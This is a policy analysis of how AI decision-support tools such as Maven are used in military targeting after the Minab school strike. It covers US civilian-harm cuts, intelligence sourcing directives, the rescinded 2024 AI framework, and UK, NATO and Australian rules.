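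This check, unlike a comparison between military databases, uses a source that did not copy the military's classification. Gbele cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic's observation that journalists identified the school as civilian from open sources alone. They did so after the strike, when they knew where to look, but software comparing coordinates would also have had the location. It would have caught the mistake as long as its maps showed the school.

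Public maps also have gaps and errors, and an adversary could add fake schools to protect its bases. A match should therefore prompt a closer look but not automatically rule out an attack, and the lack of a match should never count as evidence that a building is military. Used this way, the check takes little effort and can only make targeting more cautious.

Palantir has since added similar functions to Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, they re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it or that human reviewers may have missed, and have already caught some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the department has published how many errors the functions miss or how many false alarms they raise. Without those figures, users may again expect more from the software than it can do.

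### The civilian-harm programme

Before 2025 another group of staff might have examined the site. In 2022 the department began a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which placed specialists in the military's commands. They mapped where civilians lived and worked, assessed whether non-combatants were present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Their reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Nobody from the programme reviewed the Minab site, because the department had cut the staff and decided not to involve them in planning and operations.

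The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were not sure that such a review would have raised questions about the site. It had a reasonable chance of doing so, because a map of civilian life around the naval base should include a school less than 100 yards away. But Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, one person would need more than 62 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need just over six. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* puts the original staff at 16 rather than ten.

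ProPublica also reports that Hegseth asked the top commanders in early 2025 how far to cut the programme. None favoured eliminating it or reducing it to a small office in Washington. In a memo, Central Command warned that scaling it back would increase the "risk of target misidentification". The officers were defending the programme on military grounds, since a missile that hits a school does not destroy the intended target.

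The inspector general's report of 13 May 2026 describes how the programme stalled. The 2022 plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to finish, it had not fully completed any of the objectives. Some of the causes predated Hegseth. The department struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024.

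In February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the programme's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals by April 2026, but the department's components had already begun to act as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents.

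The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. He recommended a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy did not accept that the department needed one, so the recommendation remains unresolved.

At a House hearing two days later, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leaders that they were breaking the law. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll replied that the department remained committed to reducing civilian harm and that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Reorganisation is a better explanation for the staff transfers than for the request to repeal the law.

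Some critics thought the inspector general was too lenient. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes concerns about the office's independence, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and his successor had earlier ties to the administration. Any such bias would presumably favour the department, so it gives little reason to doubt the report's findings against the department.

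The missing database also weakened review after strikes. The Intercept reports that the commander overseeing the war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The database could have helped corroborate those reports.

Software now does some of the work of the civilian protection staff who were cut. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department has developed an AI assistant to speed up the programme's work. According to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises Turse's article, military personnel use Maven and another AI tool, AskSage, to assess where civilians are. This could help a small staff do more. But if Maven uses the same data to prepare the target list and describe the civilian surroundings,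 an outdated entry can produce a false target and then a reassuring assessment of it.

The department may now restore part of the programme, according to ProPublica. Central Command hosted a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October. The DoD Office of Inspector General has also begun to evaluate, from start to finish, the targeting cycle of Southern Command, which runs the US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

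## Standards for AI-derived intelligence

The staff who targeted the Minab school appear to have taken a conclusion from a database without re-examining the evidence behind it. US intelligence agencies have rules meant to prevent this, which require analysts to show where a claim comes from, how good the source is and how sure they are. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued the two main rules in January 2015. Neither mentions AI, but analysts who use a language model to write a report must still follow them.

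Suppose a language model translates and summarises an intercepted phone call. The caller said "the boss is at the old clinic now", but one bullet point in the summary reads "militia commander has moved to the old clinic".

### Directive 203 and the support for a judgement

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. In the clinic example, they would have to assess whether the caller was in a position to know, whether he might have been trying to deceive anyone listening, and how well the model handles his dialect. The directive also lists the age of the information as a factor. A summary the model wrote this morning is only as current as the call, which may be three weeks old.

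Analysts must also explain how uncertain their main judgements are, using fixed terms for ranges of probability, such as "unlikely" for 20–45% and "likely" for 55–80%. They must distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence, and may not put both in the same sentence. A software score can make the two easy to confuse, because it may measure only resemblance to a stored pattern. An analyst who translated such a score of 0.9 into "very likely" would be reporting a probability that nobody had estimated.

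The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. The caller's words are evidence, but the model's interpretation of "boss" as a militia commander is an assumption that its output does not label. An analyst who reads only the bullet point cannot see this assumption, and so must check the transcript or recording to follow the directive. The analyst must also state any assumption that a judgement rests on and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong.

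Analysts must then consider plausible alternatives. The boss might be the caller's employer, or a commander who went to the building for an hour to visit a relative. They must also acknowledge significant contrary information, which a summary may have left out. If the caller also said that families were sheltering in the building, a model asked to find military leaders might omit that.

These standards would expose most of the weaknesses in the clinic report, but they don't stop anyone from acting on it. ODNI sets no minimum number of sources or minimum probability. Analysts apply the standards according to a report's purpose and deadline, so an urgent report can contain less explanation. Each agency reviews a selection of its reports against the standards, ODNI runs a wider review, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. These reviews can improve later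 reports, but a commander may already have acted on a faulty one.

### Directive 206 and the original source

The second rule, ODNI's Directive 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), covers citations. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote lists who produced the source, when they produced it, and how a reader can find it. It should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis.

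For the clinic report, that source would normally be the transcript of the call, not the model's bullet point. The words "in a form appropriate for use in analysis" are open to interpretation, because an analyst who doesn't speak the caller's language might consider the AI translation the earliest usable version. The note would still have to let a reader find the recording so that another translator could check the translation. Citing only the translation would satisfy the wording but make the most likely error harder to find.

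ODNI also "strongly encourages" a summary statement that covers the sources' strengths and weaknesses and identifies which sources are "meaningfully corroborative". This optional statement is the closest either directive comes to a rule on corroboration.

The directive requires the agency to preserve a record of sources that may change or disappear, such as internet posts, phone conversations and chat transcripts, for at least a year if no other system stores them. A chatbot's answer has the same weakness, since the same question may produce a different answer tomorrow. But a year is short for targeting. The outdated entry on the Minab school stood for about nine years. If an assessment that relied on an AI summary stayed in use that long, the agency might no longer have the model's answer or the prompt.

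The directive lets an agency send out a report without full sourcing in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, as long as it reissues the report with the sources within 30 days. A strike could easily take place before then. The directive also applies only to the types of report that agencies have designated for it, so a target folder doesn't automatically need the same endnotes as an intelligence assessment.

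### When a second report adds nothing

The reason to trace each source becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose analysts initially give a 10% chance to the claim that the old clinic is a command post. In the form of odds, that is 1 to 9. They then receive the intercepted call, which they judge five times as likely to occur if the claim is true as if it is false. The call therefore multiplies the odds by five:

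$$\frac{1}{9} \times 5 = \frac{5}{9}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{5}{5+9} \approx 36\%$$

Next, an informant who knows nothing about the call reports armed men and radio equipment in the building. If this report is equally strong evidence and its possible errors have nothing to do with those of the call, it multiplies the odds by five again:

$$\frac{5}{9} \times 5 = \frac{25}{9}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{25}{25+9} \approx 74\%$$

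If an AI summary of the call replaces the informant's report, the probability stays at 36%. The call was the model's only input, so the summary would read the same whether or not the clinic was a command post, and it therefore multiplies the odds by one.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability | Term under Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% | Very unlikely |
| The call | 5 to 9 | 36% | Unlikely |
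| The call and an independent informant | 25 to 9 | 74% | Likely |
| The call and an AI summary of it | 5 to 9 | 36% | Unlikely |

An analyst who mistook the summary for a second source would report the claim as "likely" when the evidence supports only "unlikely". Counting a second summary as a third source would raise the apparent probability to about 93%, or "very likely". Even with correct calculations and the approved terms, the analyst would still overstate the probability, because all three supposed sources come from one phone call.

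Sources can also be partly independent. If a second model translates the original recording, it may correct a mistake by the first, so their agreement adds some evidence. But if the caller lied, both translations would repeat the lie. If their agreement multiplied the odds by 1.5, the probability would rise from 36% to about 45%. Analysts can rarely measure this figure, but they can at least ask which errors the two sources would share.

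Analysts could count one source twice long before AI. Language models make the mistake easier because they can reword a report many times, and two texts that share no phrases look like they come from different sources. An analyst can detect the duplication only with a provenance record, which shows where a claim came from and what people or software did to it. For the clinic report, a useful record would identify the recording, the model and its version, the prompt, the time of the summary and anyone who checked the summary against the recording. The record has to stay attached when someone copies the claim into an assessment and later into a target folder. Software could then warn the analyst that two apparently separate reports come from the same call.

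### Citing a model as a source

In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard on citing public and commercial information that also covers AI. Federal News Network reports that it applies to generative AI and to classification models, such as image classifiers. Pangea Research, which publishes explanations of intelligence standards, says the standard contains the first citation requirements for AI in this field and treats an AI tool much like a human source, whose access and reliability an analyst would describe.

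The reader needs enough detail to judge what the tool contributed. For a language model, this includes the version, the prompt and any standing instructions. For a system that recognises objects in images, it includes the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst applied. The accuracy rate is the least helpful of these for judging a single flag, since a highly accurate system can still be wrong about most of what it flags. A citation would be more informative if it gave the system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, measured in similar conditions.

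The standard also covers companies that collect and resell data. If a provider did not create the data, the analyst should cite the original owner and describe any changes to it. Two commercial platforms may both locate a phone near the clinic because they bought the same advertising data, and citing the owner could reveal that they are not independent sources.

But the standard governs only public and commercial information. An analyst who summarises a secret intercept with a language model has to rely on the general rules in Directive 206 and on a newer directive on AI.

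### The AI directive and the ethics principles

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, took effect on 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration kept it, with technical amendments to reflect its own executive orders. The directive requires agencies to design and deploy their AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206.

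It contains two rules on provenance. Agencies must track the provenance of each AI model throughout its life and enter the model in a central registry. They must also keep data traceable between a model's inputs and outputs, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". The registry could help an agency find out which model wrote the bullet point about the clinic, but only the traceability rule would let the agency trace that bullet point back to the phone call.

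People who receive data that AI produced or "substantially influenced" must be told so, for example by a watermark, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. This could stop someone from mistaking an AI summary for an independent report. The mark would be less useful if nearly every report carried it, because readers could not tell from it whether AI had corrected a spelling or invented a fact.

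Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject the software's recommendations, and they remain accountable for their analysis. The directive does not require them to check every output before using it. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected changes in performance and respond to inaccurate outputs. Most of these duties do not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who uses such a tool must still meet the older standards for the finished report.

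Directive 505 also requires agencies to follow the community's ethics guidance. ODNI published six principles in 2020, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists:

- respect for the law and integrity
- transparency and accountability
- objectivity and equity
- human-centred development and use
- security and resilience
- reliance on science and technology.

ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* sets out general norms that don't override existing laws or policies. An accompanying ethics framework guides staff who decide whether and how to buy, build or use AI, including those who only "consume" its results. The principles of objectivity and transparency agree with Directive 203, but the directive gives the analyst with the clinic report much more specific instructions.

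Separate interim guidance from 2024 covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The guidance concentrates on lawful acquisition and protecting information about Americans, according to AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), a summary in a database of AI policies. These are different problems from checking whether a model's claim is true.

### The 2024 framework

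The Biden administration set stricter limits in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 and its companion, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework applied to the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and other departments that use AI in national security systems. It banned some uses, set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses and required agencies to inventory those annually.

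Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to "produce and disseminate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs" unless they included sufficient warnings for readers to recognise that the report had no other basis. Using AI as the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence also counted as high-impact, so agencies had to follow the minimum practices.

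The word "solely" made the ban narrow. An agency could argue that the ban did not cover a report that combined ten AI summaries with one paragraph from an analyst, even if the analyst had checked none of the summaries. Because the ban also referred to intent, it might not have covered an agency that forgot the warning. Still, such a label would have helped with the clinic report by prompting the next analyst to look for the original call.

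Another rule barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, including by identifying whether non-combatants are present, unless they met two conditions. The system needed "rigorous testing and assurance" within its well-defined uses and throughout its life. Trained staff responsible for such estimates also had to oversee it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase also used in the Department of Defense's AI principles. The White House set no maximum error rate and did not specify what the staff had to look at.

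The framework was still in force during the campaign against Iran. Truthout reported that military personnel use Maven to assess where civilians are. This rule would have covered that use if the assessments preceded strikes. It is unclear whether the department had carried out the testing.

The list of bans did not mention software that proposes targets, but some of that software would have counted as high-impact. The White House presumed that AI was high-impact if it significantly influenced the classification of a person as a terrorist or other security threat and the result could affect the person's safety or liberty. A system like Lavender would fit that description. Software that labelled a building as a command post was not among the presumed high-impact uses, but it could also qualify under the general definition, which covered any AI output that served as a "principal basis" for a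 decision with significant risks to safety or human rights. Each agency decided for itself whether a use met that definition. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons remained under Directive 3000.09.

### Minimum practices and waivers

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices for high-impact uses. They had to start with a written assessment of the system's purpose, benefits, risks and possible failures. The assessment also had to cover data quality and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, agencies were not supposed to use the system.

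Agencies also had to test the system in realistic conditions, and again could not use it if the tests failed to confirm that it worked and that the risks were under control. These two rules were stricter than the Department of Defense's test manual, which lets the official in charge of a programme proceed after a poor result. But the agency that wanted the system usually judged whether it had passed. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it.

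Agencies also had to train operators on the software's limits and likely failures, guard against automation bias, make someone clearly accountable for decisions, and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. They had to keep monitoring the software and share the results with its operators. Where relevant, they had to compare its performance across demographic groups, which the Department of Defense's "equitable" principle does not specifically require.

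Nearly all of these practices were system testing and preparation. For the clinic report, they could have shown how often the model mistranslated calls and taught the analyst to expect such mistakes, but they did not require anyone to listen to this particular call.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the practices for a specific system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the practice would do one of the following:

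- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations
- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The second ground was the easiest to stretch, because an agency at war could describe almost any delay as an impediment to critical operations. Several safeguards limited this. The officer could not delegate the decision, had to report it to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days, and had to review every waiver annually. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year. The waivers applied only to the minimum practices, so no officer could use one to permit an unlabelled AI-only report or an untested casualty estimate.

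However, the chief AI officer had a conflict of interest, because the job included promoting AI in the agency, removing barriers to its use and deciding when the safeguards could lapse.

### The repeal and its replacement

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, which was the companion document to Memorandum 25, although the new memorandum does not name it. In November 2026, the intelligence community's public page *SI Ethics* still listed the framework, with "AI" in its title changed to "SI", for "Super Intelligence". A listing cannot reinstate a rescinded document, but an analyst who consulted the page could reasonably think that the framework's rules still applied.

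The new memorandum sets general requirements for testing and accountability but does not list banned or high-impact uses. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to protect rights in practice. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the administration kept the earlier language on human accountability but dropped layers of review before deployment. It also finds no dedicated mechanism to enforce the new commitments on civil liberties.

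The administration's complaint about excessive bureaucracy has some merit for the minimum practices, which required several assessments before an agency could use a new system. It is a poor argument against the warning on AI-only reports, which takes seconds to add.

A replacement may exist or be on its way. The White House gave the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a governance policy with requirements for implementation and reporting. About a week after the memorandum, Trump ordered the committee re-established under a chair from the National Security Council staff, as ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the AI policy has been issued. A classified annex was due on the same date, so some of the rules may be secret.

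The White House wants the policy to match the AI rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, which could restore some general safeguards. But civilian agencies do not estimate casualties before air strikes, so the committee would have to write any rule on those estimates separately. The standard test methods that were due in October would not change this unless they cover such estimates.

Directive 505 fills part of the gap on intelligence reports. Its notice rule covers data that AI "substantially influenced", which makes it broader than the 2024 ban on unlabelled AI-only reports. It allows exceptions for operations and security. None of the three intelligence directives has a specific rule on casualty estimates. The Department of Defense's principles and test manual still apply to its systems, but the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive parts of the manual.

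The status of Directive 505 is uncertain. It cites the National Security Act and other lasting authorities, so it did not necessarily lapse with the 2024 memorandum. But it requires the intelligence community's risk-management rules to include, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices in the rescinded framework. ODNI could keep those practices under its own authority, replace them or delete the reference. The June memorandum instructs agencies to update their policies once the new guidance is out. Until they do, staff must work out which parts of the directive still bind them.

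Congress has set a requirement that a presidential memorandum cannot repeal. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 requires the Director of National Intelligence to maintain policies on how the intelligence agencies buy, build and use AI. Those policies must follow ODNI's AI ethics guidance, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. But the law lets ODNI decide what that guidance contains, so the director could comply with much weaker principles than those of 2020.

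## Rules in the United Kingdom, NATO and Australia

The United Kingdom applies one set of AI rules to both weapons and the software that recommends targets, while the US directive on autonomy covers only weapons. NATO has agreed on principles and leaves most of the detail to its members. Australia has a policy but no published procedure for handling targets that AI recommends. These forces often fight together, so an officer from one country may have to approve a target recommended by another country's software.

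### Britain's policy and what it covers

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out Britain's policy on military AI. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry promises "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". Many states and campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean that a person must understand each use of force and be able to stop it. The British version is looser because the ministry decides how much involvement suits the context. An officer might approve every target, or might only set the area and time limit before launching a weapon that finds its own targets.

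In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned the policy into instructions for its staff, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (for Joint Service Publication). JSP 936 explicitly covers decision-support systems, including software that identifies objects for surveillance and tools that develop courses of action. It also covers large language models, which the US manual on operational testing excludes. Common office software is exempt if the material it produces carries little risk. A chatbot would probably be exempt when used to tidy up a memo, but should not be when used to summarise intercepted calls for a target folder.

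In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible. A cover note describes the document as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. A team that can't yet meet a requirement has to understand the risk and plan how to comply later.

### Who approves a system

Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that its AI projects have proper ethical checks. All of them have done so, according to the UK Defence Journal. Every year, each organisation's board sends a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials. For each agreed use of a system, staff must also set out where people are involved and who is accountable, and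 review this if the use changes.

Staff assess a project's ethical risks at the start and after any major change. The rating combines the likelihood of harm with its severity and determines who has to approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
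| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project |

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This is a weakness for targeting software, because its main safeguard is usually a person who checks each output. Suppose software nominates buildings as targets, and a team rates its risk as moderate because an analyst will examine every nomination. If analysts later get only a few seconds for each one, the real risk may be severe, although no senior official accepted it. The ministry requires teams to manage risks throughout a system's life and to withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably, but in this case the software would not have changed.

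The ministry's AI policy unit gives special attention to projects involving "AI in kinetic effects", meaning physical force, if the ethical risk is high enough. It is unclear whether the phrase includes software that only recommends targets.

In 2023, a House of Lords committee called for proper democratic oversight of AI-powered weapons and told the government to "proceed with caution". The government replied that caution was already embedded throughout its approach, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The government also declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, which the committee had wanted. JSP 936 later added checks, but they are internal. The annual statements go to an official in the ministry, and Parliament gets its assurance through ministers. The Ministry of Defence has published a summary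 of the senior officers' work, but members of Parliament can't use it to examine a particular system.

### What testers have to show

Testers must show that a system works in all the conditions it was designed for, including realistic unusual cases, and that it behaves safely outside them. A separate team verifies the finished model on data kept apart from the training data, as under the US manual. After an update, testers check the old functions as well as the new ones, because retraining can make a model lose abilities. Like the US Department of Defense, the ministry sets no maximum error rate.

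The nearest thing to a minimum standard is a comparison with the existing method. If AI replaces human work or older software, staff must consider whether the current performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may try to show that the AI is at least as good overall. This test is sensible for the ministry's example, software that plans vehicle routes, but less suitable for software that nominates targets faster than people can. Suppose analysts nominate 100 buildings a week and are wrong about five of them. Software that nominates 1,000 a week with the same 5% error rate would pass the comparison, but reviewers would have 50 mistakes to find each week instead of five.

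The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. It therefore relies on tests of overall performance, which cannot show whether a given building is a lawful target.

### Checks on a single output

JSP 936 contains sensible instructions on individual AI outputs, but the most important ones are optional. When AI gives an operator "advice", staff should identify other sources of information and where those came from. When AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should check its output further. Staff are required to state when they have used AI to produce a document or image, and this rule has none of the exceptions for operations and security that US intelligence agencies have.

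Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that the ministry gives legal questions much less space than ethical ones. They count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the relevant section of JSP 936, and find no mention of the law in the passages on assurance. Companies have no obligation to make their products comply with the law of war. Sari and Evans therefore worry that the ministry will end up with systems it must either redesign at great expense or use at the risk of breaking the law.

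The ministry requires project teams to take legal advice from the start. But an officer who had read only JSP 936 might not realise that the legal duty to verify targets may require the extra check it only recommends, if an expert is available and there is time to consult one.

Britain is now buying a lot of software that these rules cover. Computer Weekly reports that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for Asgard, a programme meant to help the Army find and strike targets faster. The ministry is also building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a study by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the web's success will depend on organisation and trust as well as technology.

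Review after strikes is a weaker part of the British system. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether the new software had made its targeting more or less accurate.

### Whether Britain will let machines choose targets

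In early June 2026, British defence officials were considering lifting a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, had told the newspaper that there should always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to take the human out when necessary because its adversaries would not care about having one.

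The summary overstates the existing rule, because Britain's published policy does not require a person to choose every target. According to Computer Weekly, the ministry's position is that weapons which "identify, select and attack targets" need human involvement appropriate to the context. This allows weapons to select targets, and Carns said that some British missiles already do so. The ministry also says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". But a weapon that chose its own targets within limits set by an officer might not count as fully autonomous, so the ministry could allow more such weapons without changing its stated policy.

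In 2014, David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission that questioned whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants. He now supports such weapons and believes a machine can attack legitimate targets in a way that reflects sound moral reasoning, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, a Bulgarian report on his interview with The Guardian. He would have people supervise the system without authorising each attack. His case depends on the software reliably recognising legitimate targets, which developers would have to demonstrate in tests.

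The 2022 formula appears to remain in force under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The ministry had committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. That would be an obvious time to explain what "context-appropriate" means for a weapon that selects targets.

Burnham has also made agreements on military AI with Ukraine and the United States. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the agreement with Ukraine lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data. They call for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already requires much of this testing, and requires the responsible senior officer to be satisfied that foreign AI and data meet British policy. The Ukrainian data are probably realistic, but testers would still have to check how a model trained on them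 performs elsewhere, where civilians and vehicles look different.

### NATO's principles and its use of Maven

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability
- bias mitigation.

NATO addresses human involvement in its second principle, under which members are to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility. The US Department of Defense uses the same phrase in its own AI principles, and both are vague about what a person has to check.

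A certification standard could make the principles more specific. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing one in November 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence, but it is unclear whether the board has finished it. A certificate could let allies avoid repeating one another's tests. It would be little evidence of how a system performs in conditions that the original testers had not considered, and it would not show whether a particular target was lawful.

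NATO's joint targeting doctrine sets out a six-phase process similar to the American one. Allies can share intelligence and plan strikes together, but each applies its own law and rules of engagement to its own forces.

In 2025 NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational command. It is unclear what checks apply to its use. A misunderstanding like the one reported at Minab, over whether Maven would flag outdated intelligence, could arise more easily in an alliance because the data may come from many governments. Users would need to know which government supplied each entry and who is responsible for keeping it current.

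RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends that European forces keep strong legal and ethical safeguards as they automate targeting. It also calls for them to change how they delegate authority so that they can operate faster and on a larger scale. If delegation means that more junior officers approve targets, those officers will need the training and access to evidence that their superiors had.

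### Australia's policy and the missing standard

Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36. Its Department of Defence repeated this commitment in an AI policy in March 2026. The policy requires AI to be lawful, its use to follow values-based principles, and controls to be proportionate.

According to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, Australia's published doctrine does not specify what a commander must do with a target recommended by AI, although work on that doctrine continues. In the article's invented example, a commander receives a target at 2.47 a.m. from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence team that the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal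 officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, puts an improvised question to the allied team and authorises the strike. The strike turns out well, but the commander was lucky that the improvised procedure was the right one.

The Cove proposes that the department publish a framework covering five phases of targeting, three speeds of operation and three roles for AI (supporting decisions, recommending actions and carrying them out). Each of the 45 combinations would have its own procedure. This would be more useful than a single phrase about human judgement, but few commanders could remember 45 procedures, so the department would have to build them into the software or group similar cases.

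The Cove also calls for a rule on when lawyers must review decision-support software again. Current policy commits the department to a review when it acquires a system, but the supplier may later update or replace the model. In February 2026 the US government ended its contract with Anthropic, which shows that a model can drop out of military use for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. An Australian unit that relied on an ally's system might then have to use a replacement that no Australian lawyer had reviewed.

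### Five draft procedures for units

Until the department issues a standard, The Cove suggests that units write their own procedures and offers five drafts as a starting point.

| Procedure | What staff would do |
|---|---|
| Confidence call-and-response | The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and a note on where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike. |
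| Bias flag | Staff tag a target if the training data are of unknown origin or came from an ally, or if the model was recently updated. |
| Second pair of eyes | A second officer must approve a strike if the risk to civilians exceeds a set level or an ally provided the recommendation. |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer goes through five questions, and the commander acknowledges them. |
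| Review after the strike | The unit records the model, its confidence score, the evidence used for verification and any data flag. Higher headquarters combines these records. |

The legal officer's script contains the best check of the five. Its first question is whether the evidence shows the target to be lawful "independent of the AI". The other questions cover the expected harm to civilians, the origin of the data, Australia's own rules of engagement and what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds. The Cove's scenario allows 30 seconds for all five questions, or six seconds for each question and its answer. The script could work at that speed only if staff had gathered the evidence beforehand.

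The confidence call-and-response is weaker because a score of 0.94 may measure only resemblance. Reading out the model's precision in similar conditions would be more useful.

The bias flag changes what staff must record and can trigger a later review, but it does not stop a strike. In a coalition that relies on one ally's software, nearly every target might carry a flag, and commanders would soon stop noticing them. A second officer could help more, mainly if they looked at different evidence or had more time.

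Australia could use the reviews after strikes to calculate an error rate for AI recommendations in real operations, but only if reviewers checked whether each target was what the model had identified. The draft leaves such details to each unit. Units would also set their own thresholds for a second approval, so two units could treat the same target differently.

### A target nominated by one ally and approved by another

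Suppose that Maven, operated by US staff, nominates a house as a militia command post during a NATO operation. The US staff accept the nomination and send the target folder to a British commander, who has to decide whether to attack.

| | Formula | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The formula applies to weapons, so it does not cover Maven's nomination. US targeting procedures and testing rules still apply. |
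| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | The formula covers British use of decision support but does not fix what the commander must check. |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Both allies have accepted the principle, but it does not divide the checks between them. |

The law of war is clearer about who is responsible. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must verify, and that includes the British commander. Sari and Evans stress that people who delegate tasks to machines keep their legal duties. By the same reasoning, the British commander may rely on American work but needs good grounds to think it reliable.

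The two allies may also judge the same evidence differently. According to the positions Sari collected, the US test is an honest belief held in good faith, while the British test is whether there is substantial doubt. If the US staff honestly believe that the house is a command post, but the British commander still has substantial doubts after reading their folder, the commander must not approve the strike without further evidence.

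The American side is best placed to verify the system because it has the test results and knows which version of the model is running. It should tell the British how often such nominations are wrong in similar conditions, how old the underlying information is and what part AI played. The US staff must also complete their own checks on the house before they forward the folder.

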